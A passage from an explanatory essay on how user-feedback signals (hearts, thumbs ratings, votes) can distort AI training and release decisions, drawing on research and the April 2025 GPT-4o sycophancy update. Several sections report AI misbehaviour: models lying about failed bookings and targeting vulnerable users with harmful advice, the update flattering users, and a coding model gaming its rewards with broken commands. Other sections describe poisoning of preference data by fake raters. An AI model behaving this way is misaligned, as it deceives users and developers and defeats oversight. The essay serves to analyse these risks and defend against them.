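*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study conducted with eBay, calls feedback tools an "important but understudied layer" of AI governance and suggests that they could help companies meet legal duties to monitor AI systems after release. But even honest users are imperfect monitors. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that chatbot users rarely give high-quality feedback, and that people short of time rely on intuition and skip verification.

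### When training and testing share a source

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a policy with their reward model for hearts, and also proposed using it to block the release of any model that would receive fewer hearts. The reward model's scores closely matched hearts in live tests of models that hadn't been trained to earn hearts. With a high weight on hearts, both the scores and the hearts rose, but the chatbot said needless goodbyes and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Judged by hearts alone, it would have looked like the best version. Han and colleagues recommend separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

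The kettle example shows how false votes could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on questions about kettles. The models recommend a certain brand with probabilities p_new and p_old, and raters choose the answer with the brand a share s of the time. If answers that don't differ on this point count as half a win each, then:

new model's win rate = 0.5 + (p_new − p_old) × (s − 0.5)

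Honest raters choose the brand 45% of the time, and a policy trained on their votes with τ = 0.1 recommends it 12% of the time. If a hired group casts a fifth of all votes, the brand's share of votes rises to 56%, and a policy trained on those votes recommends it 92% of the time. When the same mix of raters compares the two policies, the corrupted one wins 54.8% of the time, compared with 46% if only honest raters vote. Collecting more votes from the same source would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

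The result of a live test can also depend on very few reactions. In Han and colleagues' test, each version answered about a million prompts. The baseline received about 1,000 hearts, and the version with a low weight on hearts received about 97 more, a statistically significant gain. A hundred false hearts could create or conceal a difference of that size, but only if they all went to one version. Meta assigned users at random, so an outsider would have to recognize the version by its style.

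Nie and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing scores from two reward models, one trained on internal conversations and one on conversations with the public. A wide gap between the scores is a warning. This comparison helps against manipulation because an outsider who can react to public conversations can't rate internal ones. After Version 12 failed, they also began to treat very high scores as suspicious, and they now aim for a new version to win no more than 65% of comparisons with its predecessor. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise argues that developers should test the reward mechanism itself, not only the model it produces.

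Feedback doesn't have to be false to cause this kind of failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, because admitting the failure earned poor ratings.

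In a therapy scenario, only some of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and toxic language often changed little. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but removed little of the model's harmful behavior. Filtering with an AI judge worked somewhat better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

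The researchers acknowledge that language models played the users and that some scenarios were unrealistic. They list deliberate manipulation as one reason real feedback might reward harmful behavior. Their result also suggests a limit on such manipulation. If false accounts look different from ordinary ones, a model might learn to misbehave mainly towards the people behind those accounts.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

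The best-documented case of user feedback shifting a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's written principles, and are liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

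OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's tests before launch did not detect the problem. Its evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of signal helped both train and approve the model. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

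*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and praise users.

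OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The rollback restored a version from March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A test that compares each version only with the previous one could miss a fault that grows over several updates.

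It isn't clear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither of the company's accounts reports what happened when it removed the thumbs signal alone.

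The feedback came from real users, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to fake accounts or coordinated voting, so the incident is not a case of contamination. It does show that a feedback signal can help change a model used by 500 million people a week, and that the change can score well on the company's own measures of approval. A manipulator would probably have far less influence, because false ratings would be a small share of all clicks.

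OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early testing phase. It trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, using a sycophancy score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early live tests, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

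These results are encouraging, but if the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, the model may partly have learned to satisfy that grader. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an outside comparison, by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, that also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a further update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

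User approval still influenced the product. GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each question, kept learning from users' preferences and choices. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Who might corrupt the feedback

The table lists four ways false or synthetic ratings could affect AI models. The last column is a judgment, because the evidence on trained models comes mostly from experiments.

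| Scenario | Motive | Access | Evidence so far | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial promotion | Sales or trading profits | Forum accounts, posts and chatbot reactions | A large trade in fake reviews, and experiments on models | Many small biases on narrow subjects |
| Political influence | Changing how chatbots discuss an issue | The same accounts, often with more money and patience | Experiments with false news | Small on popular issues, larger on obscure ones and in less common languages |
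| Sabotage of a rival | Making a competitor's model worse | Accounts on the rival's product | Harm from training on real users' praise for bad answers | Narrow faults more likely than a general decline |
| AI agents as raters | Saving their owners time | Real accounts, with the owners' permission | Simulated feeds, and a related case at OpenAI | Unknown now, potentially the broadest |

Commercial promotion is the most likely of the four to be happening already, because fake ratings can bring in more from sales than they cost. Someone who holds shares in a company might also have a motive to plant false financial news of the kind Hillel and colleagues planted. The damage would usually be limited to one subject, but developers might miss it because they have little reason to test a model's opinions on kettles or small companies.

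A political campaign to skew preference data would be more likely to succeed on a local dispute, or in a language with little such data, than on a famous controversy. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's reward model favored English replies even when users wrote in Hindi. Extra preference pairs and training examples cut the chatbot's language failures from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test. Although these corrections were made in good faith, the result suggests that targeted data can have a large effect where a reward model has learned little.

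Someone could sabotage a rival's model by praising bad answers and rejecting good ones. Real users sometimes do this for their own reasons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied public chat logs from Chatbot Arena and from WildChat, which offered free use of GPT models in exchange for the conversations. In the Arena logs, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage harmful answers. The paper also found that training a model to promote praised answers and suppress criticized ones can make it worse.

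Products that learn quickly may be both easier to disrupt and easier to repair. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its model every five hours. The model learned to exploit these rewards in at least two ways, which Cursor later fixed. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

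Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to finish their work are harder to fool than a benchmark. This argument is good when feedback is honest, but it fails if the users are fake. Jackson and colleagues also test every version before release and collect billions of tokens for each update, so a saboteur would struggle to cause a broad decline unnoticed. A fault in one rarely used programming library would be easier to miss.

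If millions of AI agents that rate things for their owners run on a few models and share the same tastes, they could push the ratings of many subjects in the same direction without a coordinated campaign. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a similar way for tastes to pass from one model to the next. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favored metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

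The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI found many examples of it in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality but mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. The habit came from OpenAI's own reward, not outside agents, so the case doesn't measure the risk from agents' ratings, but it shows that an unintended preference can reach a later model before its developer finds the cause. A slight preference for one kind of argument would be much harder to find than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

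### How much leading developers depend on public ratings

The strongest reason to doubt that this is a serious risk is that leading developers have better sources of feedback. They can check mathematics and code automatically, judge answers against written principles, use AI feedback and pay private raters. Public approval was only one of the signals OpenAI listed in 2025. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators because user signals remained noisy "despite extensive filtering". Corrupting public votes would have little effect on a model trained mostly in these other ways.

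This is convincing for mathematics and much of programming, but less so for open models built on public data. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on feedback in the WildChat logs, warns that the model may contain biases, and advises others to verify it before use. Feedback in public logs is also hard to measure, because someone must infer from each message whether the user was pleased. When Yuhan Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort messages in full conversations into positive, negative or no feedback, it was right only 55% of the time. A developer who reuses a reward model like this may inherit errors from both false ratings and misread honest ones, even without handling the original conversations.

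The better sources also have limits where answers can't be checked. Nie and colleagues contrast technical tasks, which have verifiable rewards, with conversation, where the goals are ambiguous and subjective. Developers can write a principle that a chatbot should be warm without flattering people, but someone still has to judge whether an answer follows it. That judge may be an AI model with its own biases or a paid rater who secretly consults one. These are also the questions on which developers most need to know what people really think.

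Even when public ratings play a small role in training, they can influence which model a company releases, as they did in April 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any developer relies on such feedback. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 on disclosing how it acquired the data for o3 and o4-mini. The company had said only that the data included public information, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.
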